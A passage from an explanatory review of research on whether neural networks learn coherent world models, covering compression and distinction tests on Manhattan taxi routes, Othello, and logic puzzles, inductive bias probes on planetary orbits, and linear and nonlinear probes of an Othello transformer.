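This table uses fewer samples than the main results, so its second row differs slightly from them. With a low threshold, the network accepts almost everything, so it makes few compression errors but misses most real differences. No threshold brings all three scores close to 1, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network has an incoherent world model at any threshold, which is true if coherence means perfection. At 0.0001, however, the network makes nearly all the right distinctions and passes the compression test for about four in five states, a much milder failure than the headline figure suggests. The shortest-paths network does badly on distinction at every threshold.

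They also tried accepting a token if it was among the network's top few choices, or if it belonged to the smallest set of likely tokens that covers a fixed share of the probability. The random-walks network again did best, but its scores were not all perfect. With the share set at 99.9%, its compression score was 0.73 and both distinction scores were 1.00.

### Redrawing the street map

Scores like these are hard to picture, so Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that a network's routes imply. They sampled routes for 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections and no streets, then follows each route turn by turn:

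1. If the map already has a street in the required direction, the algorithm follows it.
2. If it doesn't, but the real Manhattan does, the algorithm adds the real street.
3. If neither has one, the algorithm invents a street to some intersection nearby, choosing the one that lets the rest of the route continue for longest.

In the main version, an intersection can have at most four outgoing streets and no street can be longer than half a mile. The algorithm gives up on a route that it can't fit within these limits or that doesn't end at its destination.

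The map for the random-walks network contains many impossible streets. Some are labelled northwest but head east, and some would have to pass over other streets. Every network's map had impossible streets under every setting the researchers tried.

A network that had learned a perfect map might also generate routes that produce an inaccurate drawing if it occasionally output the wrong turn. To check this, Vafa and colleagues took valid routes and changed the label of a random turn in some of them, so that the share of invalid routes matched the network's. The map they drew from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the network's routes. They concluded that the network's errors were not just occasional mislabeled turns.

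The control supports that conclusion, but it doesn't rule out every way in which a network with a good map could go wrong. Changing one label leaves the rest of the route intact, so the algorithm can usually fit the change by adding one false street to the correct next intersection, after which every later turn fits again. If a network has learned the streets but loses track of where the taxi is, its later turns would suit some other part of the city, and the algorithm would have to add false streets to fit them. The reconstructed map would then look incoherent even if the network's own map wasn't. Beckmann and colleagues also object that a map reconstructed from outputs can't distinguish a bad map from a failure to locate the taxi on a good one, and their internal analysis favours the second explanation.

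The random pairs were also harder than the pairs the networks had trained on. Over 95% of routes were valid for pairs like those in the training data, but only 65% to 80% were valid for the random pairs. Vafa and colleagues redrew the maps from 50,000 routes between pairs from the training distribution and still found impossible streets.

### Forcing a detour

In the detour test, the network gives directions as usual, but at each step there is a fixed chance that the researchers replace its turn with another legal one. A random detour uses any legal turn, and an adversarial detour uses the legal turn the network ranked lowest. The researchers always leave a way to reach the destination in under 100 moves. For adversarial detours, the share of valid routes was:

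| Training data | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The 1% column makes the shortest-paths network look better at handling detours than it is. A ride in the shortest-paths data averages about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly two thirds of rides have no detour. The network completed 66% of its rides, which suggests that it failed on nearly every ride with even one detour.

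Vafa and colleagues interpret this fragility as a result of faulty world models, and they note that the network with the best scores on their metrics also handled detours best. But the pattern may also reflect differences in training data. After a detour, a ride is no longer the shortest route from its origin, so it is unlike anything the first network was trained on. The best-scoring network was trained on random walks, which include many such rides. The detour test therefore measures how well a network handles unfamiliar sequences, and an accurate map helps with that but may not be enough.

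Later results also weaken the case for a link between the two tests. Beckmann and colleagues compared the large random-walks network with a much smaller one trained for longer on the same data. The two networks had almost identical compression scores, at 0.524 and 0.523, but the small network reached its goal on 77.5% of adversarial detour rides and the large one on 63.1%.

### Othello

The metrics gave a clearer verdict on the two Othello networks of Li, Hopkins and colleagues. One had learned from championship games and the other from synthetic games made of legal moves, and on the next-token test and a board probe they looked similar. Vafa and colleagues sampled pairs of openings that lead to the same board and found:

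| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The detour test led to the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the championship network completed only 5% of its games legally, while the synthetic-game network completed 97%. The synthetic-game network still completed 97% when they replaced half its moves with the legal moves it ranked lowest.

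The success on synthetic games shows that a trained transformer can pass these strict tests. The failure on championship games is harder to interpret. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so a good predictor of their games should reject those moves too. The opening may also carry information that the board doesn't. If two openings reach the same board but one is typical of stronger players, a good predictor's forecasts would differ afterwards, and the test would count this as a compression error. These points could account for some of the low scores, but not for the illegal moves the network makes after a detour. However, a game with random moves in it is again very different from the championship games the network learned from.

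### Language models on puzzles and chess

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models on a small logic puzzle. Three people sit in three seats, and the model receives statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". A state is the set of seatings still possible, and a new statement is legal if it agrees with at least one of them. Since the researchers couldn't read the token probabilities, they asked each model whether a given statement could be added, and let it reason step by step before answering. To test compression, they gave each model two lists of statements that leave the same seatings possible and checked whether it judged five further statements the same way after both.

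GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fully determined the seating, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. Qwen 1.5 (110B) had the best compression score, 0.53, and no model's distinction recall exceeded 0.57.

These scores are less damning than they look, because here too a single disagreement fails the pair. If a model judges each statement correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, it will give matching answers on one statement about 75% of the time and on all five only about 23%. GPT-4's score is therefore what we would expect from a fairly good but unreliable reasoner. Vafa and colleagues are right that solving the full puzzle doesn't demonstrate a consistent grasp of partial information, but we can't tell from the score whether the model lacks that grasp or applies it unreliably.

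The results are also from 2024, and the models tested have long been superseded. Two later studies tested newer models, but neither measured whether a model treats equivalent histories alike, so they can't update the 2024 scores. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the best model, GPT-oss-120B, solved 69% of a set of riddles. All the models found seating puzzles hard, often placing the first few people correctly and then breaking an early condition when placing a later person. *From Word to World* (2025) tested whether language models could predict the next state of text-based environments. In one that simulates science experiments, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 three examples raised its accuracy from 57% to 73%, while smaller open models trained directly on state changes reached 98%.

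In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the moves of real chess games and asked it to write out the resulting board. Comparing the predicted and true boards square by square can be misleading, because a board that is missing only a king has more than 98% of its squares right but is not a valid position. So they compared the legal continuations of the two boards instead. Precision is the probability that a random legal continuation of m moves from the predicted board is also legal from the true board. Recall is the probability that a random legal continuation of m moves from the true board is also legal from the predicted one.

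This probability shrinks quickly with m. If a continuation survives each step with the same probability p, it survives m steps with probability pᵐ, so simple sampling would need a number of continuations exponential in m to measure it. Harang and colleagues instead estimated the survival rate at each step and multiplied the results. With constant p, the number of samples this method needs grows only with the square of m.

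The experiment measured precision over the next four moves in 10,000 games, split into five groups and cut to lengths between 5 and 50 moves. Average precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to about 0.015 for the longest. If the survival rate is the same at each of the four moves, it fell from 88% to 35% per move. GPT-4o's probability of producing a legal next move stayed close to 1, so the next-token test would not have detected this decline.

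Writing down a board is a different task from playing, and Harang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may track the state but fail to write it out correctly. They also found that the method is sensitive to the wording of the prompt. A correct board is therefore good evidence that a model can work out the state, but an incorrect one is only weak evidence that it can't. Still, the fall in accuracy with length matches the newer models' results on the hierarchy of state-tracking tasks described in the previous section.

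### Training a network to compress

If ordinary transformers fail to treat equivalent histories alike, one response is to change how they learn. Next-token prediction puts no direct pressure on a transformer to summarize the past, because attention can look up any earlier token when needed. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add such pressure. Let hₜ be the final-layer activations after token t. During training, a small second network f has to predict the next activations from the current ones and the next token alone:

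ĥₜ₊₁ = hₜ + f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

The transformer learns to predict tokens as usual and also to produce activations that make this second prediction possible. The equation has the same form as an automaton's transition function. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both predictions are perfect, hₜ is a "belief state", meaning that it contains all the information from the past that is relevant to predicting the future. The proof works backwards from the last hidden state, which is enough to predict the last token. If hₜ₊₁ is enough to predict everything after it, then so is hₜ, because hₜ is enough to predict the next token, and the two together determine hₜ₊₁. After training, the transformer runs without the second network.

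They trained on the random-walks data and compared their method with ordinary training and with two methods that predict several future tokens at once. In this version of the detour test, a random legal turn replaced the network's choice 75% of the time.

| Training method | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multi-token prediction | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
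| Joint multi-token prediction | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next-latent prediction | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

The map redrawn from the new network's routes still had false streets, but they were sparse and mostly local.

The 0.71 that Teoh and colleagues reported is not comparable with the 0.50 that Vafa and colleagues reported. Teoh and colleagues trained a narrower network with 48 layers for six passes through the data instead of one. They tested only pairs of intersections at most 50 steps apart, because they wanted to measure knowledge of the map and not long-range planning. Under these conditions an ordinary transformer already scored 0.65, so the new objective accounts for only 0.06 of the difference. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code on both networks, the one trained with the new objective scored 0.556 and the ordinary transformer scored 0.523. This advantage is about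 half as large, and both scores are well below those Teoh and colleagues reported.

The table is also further evidence that compression and robustness do not always improve together. Multi-token prediction matched the new method on detours without improving compression over ordinary training. Joint multi-token prediction halved the compression score but still did slightly better on detours.

The variety of routes in the training data seems to matter more than the training method. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the shortest-paths set with a related method, which predicts several tokens ahead and ties each prediction to the activations the network later produces on the true route. Over 99% of the routes were valid, but compression rose only from 0.108 to 0.143 and distinction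 recall stayed near 0.2. In the original study, the random-walks network scored 0.50 on compression with plain next-token prediction. That network was also larger and trained on far more data, but the noisy-shortest-paths network was just as large and scored only 0.05.

### Locating the failure

A compression score depends on whether the network recognizes that two routes end at the same place, and on whether it can then keep track of the taxi through continuations that may be several times longer than the routes. Beckmann and colleagues changed the test to separate these two abilities. They chose 60 intersections, fixed two 12-move routes to each, and then varied only the destination, so that the continuations became longer while the routes stayed the same.

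| Distance to destination (moves) | Typical continuation (moves) | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

The network was nearly perfect when the destination was nearby, and its score fell as illegal moves became more common in the continuations. If it had treated the two routes as ending in different places, it should have done badly even with a nearby destination. So despite the name "compression", the low average score doesn't mainly reflect a failure to merge equivalent routes. Distance to the destination matters more than continuation length alone, since the last two rows have continuations of almost the same length but very different scores.

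High scores can mislead too. Beckmann and colleagues tracked a small network during training and found a compression score of 0.404 after only 200 updates, when just 1.8% of its routes stayed on real streets. The score was 0 after 1,500 updates and 0.484 at the end of training. The early network gave matching outputs after both routes because it made the same mistakes after each, much like the Connect-4 model that allows everything. Beckmann and colleagues recommend trusting the compression score only when a network also does reasonably well at its task.

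All of these tests need a known automaton, which Vafa and colleagues call their main limitation. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) adapts the idea to ordinary prompts by replacing the state with what the user wants. Differently worded prompts with the same intent should then lead to the same distribution of responses. Comparing whole distributions avoids the threshold ε and suits a domain where many answers are acceptable. But the researcher still has to decide which prompts are equivalent, and ordinary language has no known automaton to check that decision against.

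## Testing how a network extends to new tasks

The tests in the previous section score a trained network, unchanged, on the kind of task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) train the network a little further on new tasks and examine its predictions. Their guiding example is the step from Kepler to Newton. Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit, an ellipse with the sun at one focus. With his mechanics, Isaac Newton could make the same predictions and also calculate other things, such as how strongly the sun pulls on the planet. If a network trained on orbits has learned Newton's mechanics, it should need only a few examples to start predicting forces.

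### Predictions that depend only on the state

A learner that has seen a few examples must extend them to new cases. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no way of doing this is better than any other when averaged over all the functions that could have produced the examples. Each learner does well on some functions and badly on others, and the functions it tends to settle on are its inductive bias.

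A world model restricts the functions a learner considers for a new task to those that depend only on the state. On the four-corner street, "Is the taxi at corner 2?" is such a function, but "Was the last move E?" is not, because a taxi can reach corner 2 from either side. After a few labelled rides, a learner whose inductive bias matches the street would give the same label to any two rides that end at the same corner.

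Vafa and colleagues test for this with an inductive bias probe, which, despite its name, doesn't read activations. For a world with finitely many states, it works as follows:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1. All sequences that end in that state share its label.
2. Take 100 sequences with their labels and fine-tune a copy of the network on them, which means training it further on this small dataset.
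3. Record the copy's predictions for held-out sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Sample 2,000 held-out sequences and compare the predictions for pairs of them across all the copies.

The probe doesn't check whether the predicted labels are correct. If no labelled example came from a certain state, either label is a reasonable prediction for it. What matters is which sequences get the same prediction. Write m̂(x) for a fine-tuned copy's prediction for sequence x. The two scores are:

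R-IB = the probability that m̂(x) = m̂(x′), when x and x′ end in the same state

D-IB = 1 − the probability that m̂(x) = m̂(x′), when x and x′ end in different states

R-IB measures whether a network makes the same predictions for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it makes different predictions for inputs in different states. They are the counterparts of compression and distinction for a network that is learning a new task.

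Suppose the only labelled rides are "E W E", which ends at corner 2, and "E W E E E W", which ends at corner 3. Of the four held-out rides, "E" and "E E W" end at corner 2, and "E E" and "E E E W" end at corner 3. The table shows what three hypothetical learners predict for these four rides, in that order. The first learner uses the taxi's corner, and the second uses only the last move. The third uses only the set of legal next moves. That set is the same at both corners, so the two labels conflict, and the learner uses the label of the first labelled ride.

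| Labels of corners 2 and 3 | Uses the corner | Uses the last move | Uses the legal next moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| R-IB | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| D-IB | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The ideal learner has a D-IB of only 1/2, because two states get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The last column shows that a high R-IB, like a high compression score, means little by itself.

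The scores depend only on whether two sequences share a state, so a researcher doesn't have to guess how the network encodes the state. Vafa and colleagues see this as an advantage over ordinary probes.

### The general version and its oracle

In physics, states vary continuously, and two orbits almost never share one exactly. The general version of the probe therefore replaces agreement with predictability:

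Î(x, x′) = − min over h of E[ ℓ( h(m̂(x)), m̂(x′) ) ]

Here E is the average over all the fine-tuned copies, ℓ is a measure of error such as the squared difference, and h is a function from a set that the researcher chooses. Î is high if one can work out a copy's prediction for x′ from its prediction for x, whatever that copy has learned.

The researcher then calculates the same quantity for an oracle, a learner that receives the true state and fits the best admissible function of it to each dataset. The admissible functions might be the linear ones or the smooth ones. For the oracle, inputs with similar states are highly predictable from each other. To test whether this also holds for the network, the researcher groups pairs of inputs by the oracle's value and plots the network's average in each group. If the network extrapolates just as the oracle does, the points will lie on the 45-degree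 line. If the labels are 0 or 1 and every function of a finite set of states is admissible, the oracle's predictability takes only two values, and the calculation reduces to R-IB and D-IB.

### Planets and forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. For each coordinate, they divided the range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the earth to the sun) into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. The full dataset had 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions.

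The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position. At 100 steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The inductive bias probe used 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of this state. The results for the fine-tuned copies were far from the 45-degree line. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

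Vafa and colleagues also found a poor inductive bias in a network trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, each of which noticeably moves the other, even though the network saw two outputs from every test orbit during fine-tuning. This result helps answer the objection that some of the state is invisible when a light planet orbits a heavy star. The planet's mass has almost no effect on such an orbit, so nobody could infer it from the positions.

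The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force between the sun and each of the eight planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on their orbits. By Newton's law, this force pulls the planet straight towards the sun and is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The network predicted the force poorly at the other points. A simple learner that received the true state and copied from the two most similar labelled points predicted it well.

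To find out what law the network was using, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from thousands of simulated systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. They ran the search on five samples, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). For the learner with the true state, the search found Newton's law all five times. They conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample.

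That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the five "galaxies" were random samples from one test set. It seems more likely that no short formula fits the predictions and that the search returned a different bad fit each time. Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The experiment shows that the network's force predictions don't follow Newton's law, but it gives little reason to think that the network contains five other laws.

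A smaller experiment tested three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the positions of a planet at 450 times, with the force magnitude for ten of them, and had to fill in the other magnitudes without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. All three models could state Newton's law, but they failed to recognize that it applied. Newer models may do better.

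### Lattices and Othello

The next world is a lattice, which resembles the street, except that the taxi can also stay where it is. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on random legal sequences from lattices with two to five positions, and five more on Othello games. The five kinds were transformers, two recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2). All of them passed the next-token test. Their predictions were legal 100% of the time on the five-position lattice and over 99% of the time on Othello.

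For comparison, the researchers applied the inductive bias probe to networks that started the small tasks from random weights. Each cell shows the score without pretraining, followed by the score with pretraining.

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
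| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the lattice, pretraining made every network respect the state more, but scores fell as the number of positions grew, and the transformer scored lowest. On Othello, pretraining left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB considerably, so by these measures, learning to play Othello made the transformer worse at using the board for new tasks.

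The untrained transformer's high scores may result from the choice of test sequences, since its random weights encode nothing about Othello. The researchers used 210 openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders, along with the shorter sequences that begin them. Two of these sequences can lead to the same board only if they contain the same moves, since each move fills one square. A network that roughly adds up its inputs, regardless of their order, would therefore almost automatically give similar predictions for sequences that lead to the same board. It would also distinguish most pairs of boards, because most of the shorter sequences contain different moves.

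Pretraining looks much more useful on natural tasks. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to answer questions about the board, and the transformer's accuracy was:

| Question | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Does black or white have more tiles? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more tiles in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more tiles along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

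These results are compatible with the low D-IB because the probe assigns labels to boards at random. Two boards that differ by a single tile are as likely to have different labels as two boards with nothing in common. A network might represent the whole board and still tend to predict similar labels for similar boards, which is reasonable for most real tasks but lowers D-IB. The general version of the probe can account for this tendency through the choice of admissible functions, but the Othello version treats all functions of the board as equally plausible.

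Vafa and colleagues report that the probe's scores correlate with accuracy on these questions. The coefficients range widely, from 0.46 to 0.97, depending on the question and the measure, and they come from only a few networks. Among the pretrained networks, the RNN had the highest D-IB on Othello but the lowest accuracy on all three questions.

### Grouping positions by their legal moves

If the networks don't extrapolate from the board, they may instead group together positions with the same legal next moves, as the third learner in the worked example does. Vafa and colleagues suspected this, and next-token prediction would encourage it, because a network that only has to produce a legal move doesn't need to distinguish such positions at that moment.

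Researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks to write out the Othello board. The boards they produced often contained errors, but even the incorrect boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true board. In those cases, the networks had recovered enough of the board to determine the legal next moves.

They then calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states that have the same legal moves and pairs that have different legal moves. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed, and the RNN scored 0.52 and 0.80. All five architectures scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, on both Othello and the lattice.

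The networks tend to merge states that allow the same moves, but only partly. A network that used only the legal moves would score 0 on the first kind of pair. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike in other ways, which could explain the merging instead. On the five-position lattice, for example, positions 2, 3 and 4 have the same legal moves but are also neighbours, while positions 1 and 5 are at opposite ends. A network that generalized from each position to nearby ones would show a similar gap, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. A network that groups states by legal moves may still have a map, and Beckmann and colleagues describe a benefit of such grouping in the Manhattan network.

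### Kepler's model or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the orbit network had failed. Vafa and colleagues had tested the outputs of fine-tuned copies of the network and had not looked for forces in the activations, so Liu and colleagues aren't quite right to summarize that study as showing that the network's internal representations don't encode gravity.

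Liu and colleagues looked inside the released network, starting with its token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token. For each of the coordinates x and y, they searched for the direction in the embeddings that best matched the true values. The fit had an R² of only about 0.86 for both. A circular orbit projected onto these directions became four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle.

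They blame the 7,000 bins. Each bin is about 0.014 astronomical units wide, and its embedding starts out random, so at first the vectors for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the range. The network has to learn from data which bins are close together. In small experiments with sine waves, they found that the quality of the learned map depends on the amount of training data D and the number of bins V roughly as follows:

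1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

This could explain much of the failure to predict forces. The force always points towards the sun, so its direction is easy to compute from the planet's position. But fine-tuning on a few labelled points involves only a few of the bins, and the network can extend what it learns to the others only if it represents neighbouring bins similarly. The explanation is incomplete, though, because the network's predictions are far too accurate for it to confuse nearby positions, so it must have precise positions in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may store the map nonlinearly, and an R² for the embeddings doesn't measure what later layers compute.

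Liu and colleagues next trained smaller networks on simpler data and made three changes. First, they replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, so that the network receives the spatial map as part of its input. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attributed that result to small errors that build up when a network continues an orbit from its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Second, they added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins.

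The third change was to the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use. Newton's mechanics needs only two. The difference between them gives the velocity and the force gives the change in velocity, so for a short time step Δt:

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + a(rₜ)Δt², where a(r) = −GM · r/|r|³

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. Kepler's approach is to fit an ellipse to all the past positions and continue along it.

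To tell which approach a network had learned, Liu and colleagues trained linear probes for the quantities each one uses. For Newton, these were the size of the force and its x and y components. For Kepler, they were the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation. They tried every layer and took the best fit for each quantity:

| Context length | R² for forces (Newton) | R² for the ellipse (Kepler) |
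|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

At intermediate context lengths, the balance shifted steadily from one set of quantities to the other. The long-context networks also predicted orbits more accurately, which makes sense because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian world model and a long context produces a Keplerian one.

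The evidence for this is suggestive, but it shows only what can be decoded from the networks. Liu and colleagues did not alter the encoded force or ellipse to see whether the predicted orbit changed. All their orbits had the same value of GM, so the force is a fixed function of the planet's current position, and two positions are enough to determine the whole ellipse. Both networks therefore had enough information to compute either set of quantities, and an R² of 0.9 still means that a quantity is largely decodable. The difference between 0.9 and 0.999 shows which quantities are easier to decode from a network, and perhaps which it uses.

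Shortening the context also wouldn't carry over directly to the original data. The stars in those simulations had between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of our sun, and a network would need at least three positions, rather than two, to work out how strongly a star pulls. Liu and colleagues didn't rerun the inductive bias probe on their networks, so nobody has shown that the "Newtonian" network would learn forces from a few examples.

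Even so, their reply shows that the original result is ambiguous. The probe compares a network with a single world model chosen by the researcher, a limitation that Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. A network that predicts orbits by fitting ellipses should fail a test for Newton's state, but it would be odd to say that it has learned nothing about how planets move. Liu writes in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that "world models are not unique". Several models may work equally well when a network has only one task. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, because Newton's laws apply to chaotic motion but ellipses don't help predict it.

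### What fine-tuning contributes to the score

An inductive bias score depends on the fine-tuning method as well as the network. Vafa and colleagues found that the pretrained Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36 when fine-tuned on ten labelled examples, but scores of 0.58 and 0.85 with 500 examples. The pretrained network was the same in both cases, so neither pair of scores is a definitive measure of its world model. Comparing networks under identical fine-tuning settings helps, but the best settings for one network may not be the best for another.

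Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, found the same problem with the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. They pretrained small transformers on sixteen properties of permutations and then gave them twenty examples of a new property. Pretraining improved accuracy over an untrained network by 11.7 percentage points at a low learning rate, but by only 3.0 points at a rate thirty times higher.

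The choice of new task matters at least as much. In another experiment, Meng and colleagues pretrained a transformer on eight integer tasks and fine-tuned it on twenty examples of subtracting one from a number, after which it reached 72% accuracy. When they left the task of adding one out of pretraining, accuracy fell to 17%. Removing a task also gave the others more training, so the missing task may not explain the whole drop. On sorting, also with twenty examples, accuracy stayed at 0% even after pretraining on all eight tasks. A researcher who tested only subtraction would therefore credit the network with knowing much more about integers than one who tested only sorting. The inductive bias probe reduces this problem by averaging over many random tasks, but these are unlike any that people care about.

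A network can also fail a transfer test even when it clearly represents the state. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer to answer seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The network received only code numbers for the cities, but it developed an internal world map from which a linear probe could read their coordinates. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them at a time. Fine-tuning on angles let the network use the new cities in the other tasks too, but after fine-tuning on distances it could use them only for distances.

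The reason seems to be that fine-tuning on distances didn't put the invented cities on the existing map. Park trained a probe on real cities and used it to locate the invented ones. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning included distances as when it didn't. A network that had the invented cities in its data from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location in the middle of an ocean didn't cause the errors. Park describes these findings as correlational and doesn't know what makes distances different. But they show that further training can bypass a good map that a network already has and uses. This undercuts the inductive bias probe's supposed advantage, that the way a network encodes the state doesn't matter. The definitions of R-IB and D-IB don't include the encoding, but it may affect what fine-tuning can use.

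Planetary orbits are a similar case. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers much like the original orbit network, with about 109 million parameters and 7,000 bins per coordinate. They fine-tuned them on 25 force labels per orbit and measured how well the predicted force directions matched the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. The ordinary network averaged 0.34. A network that used positions relative to the star and also learned to predict how its own activations would change over time averaged 0.54.

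Christou and colleagues also trained a network to output the true forces as a side task throughout pretraining. This pushed its activations directly towards encoding force, yet the network averaged only 0.28 after the same fine-tuning. These averages come from one pretraining run per network and vary widely between orbits, so the ranking may not be reliable. But low scores on this task can't be due to missing information, because the input includes the positions of the planet and the star, and the force always points from one to the other.

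## Finding and changing the state inside a network

Fine-tuning may fail to use a state that the network already represents, so a low score on a new task doesn't show that the state is missing. A more direct approach is to look for the state in the activations and then try to change it. Many of the methods for this come from work on one small network, the Othello transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained in 2022.

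In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current board.

The network had eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. After it trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

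### How to build a probe

A probe for the Othello board takes four steps:

1. Run the network on many games and save the residual stream at a chosen layer after each move.
2. Use an ordinary program to work out the true board after each move, and label each saved vector with the contents of the 64 squares.
3. For each square, train a classifier to predict the label from the vector. The network's own weights stay fixed.
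4. Count the classifier's errors on vectors that it didn't see in training.

Li and colleagues used the labels black, white and empty. Their linear probe computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, and a function called softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. The nonlinear probe has an extra layer in between:

linear: p = softmax(Wx)

nonlinear: p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

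Here x is the saved vector, W, W₁ and W₂ are the probe's weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At the best layer for each network, the error rates were:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe recovered almost the whole board from the network trained on random games. The same kind of probe did poorly on an untrained network, so the probe's success depends on something the trained network learned. The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

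### Black and white, or mine and yours

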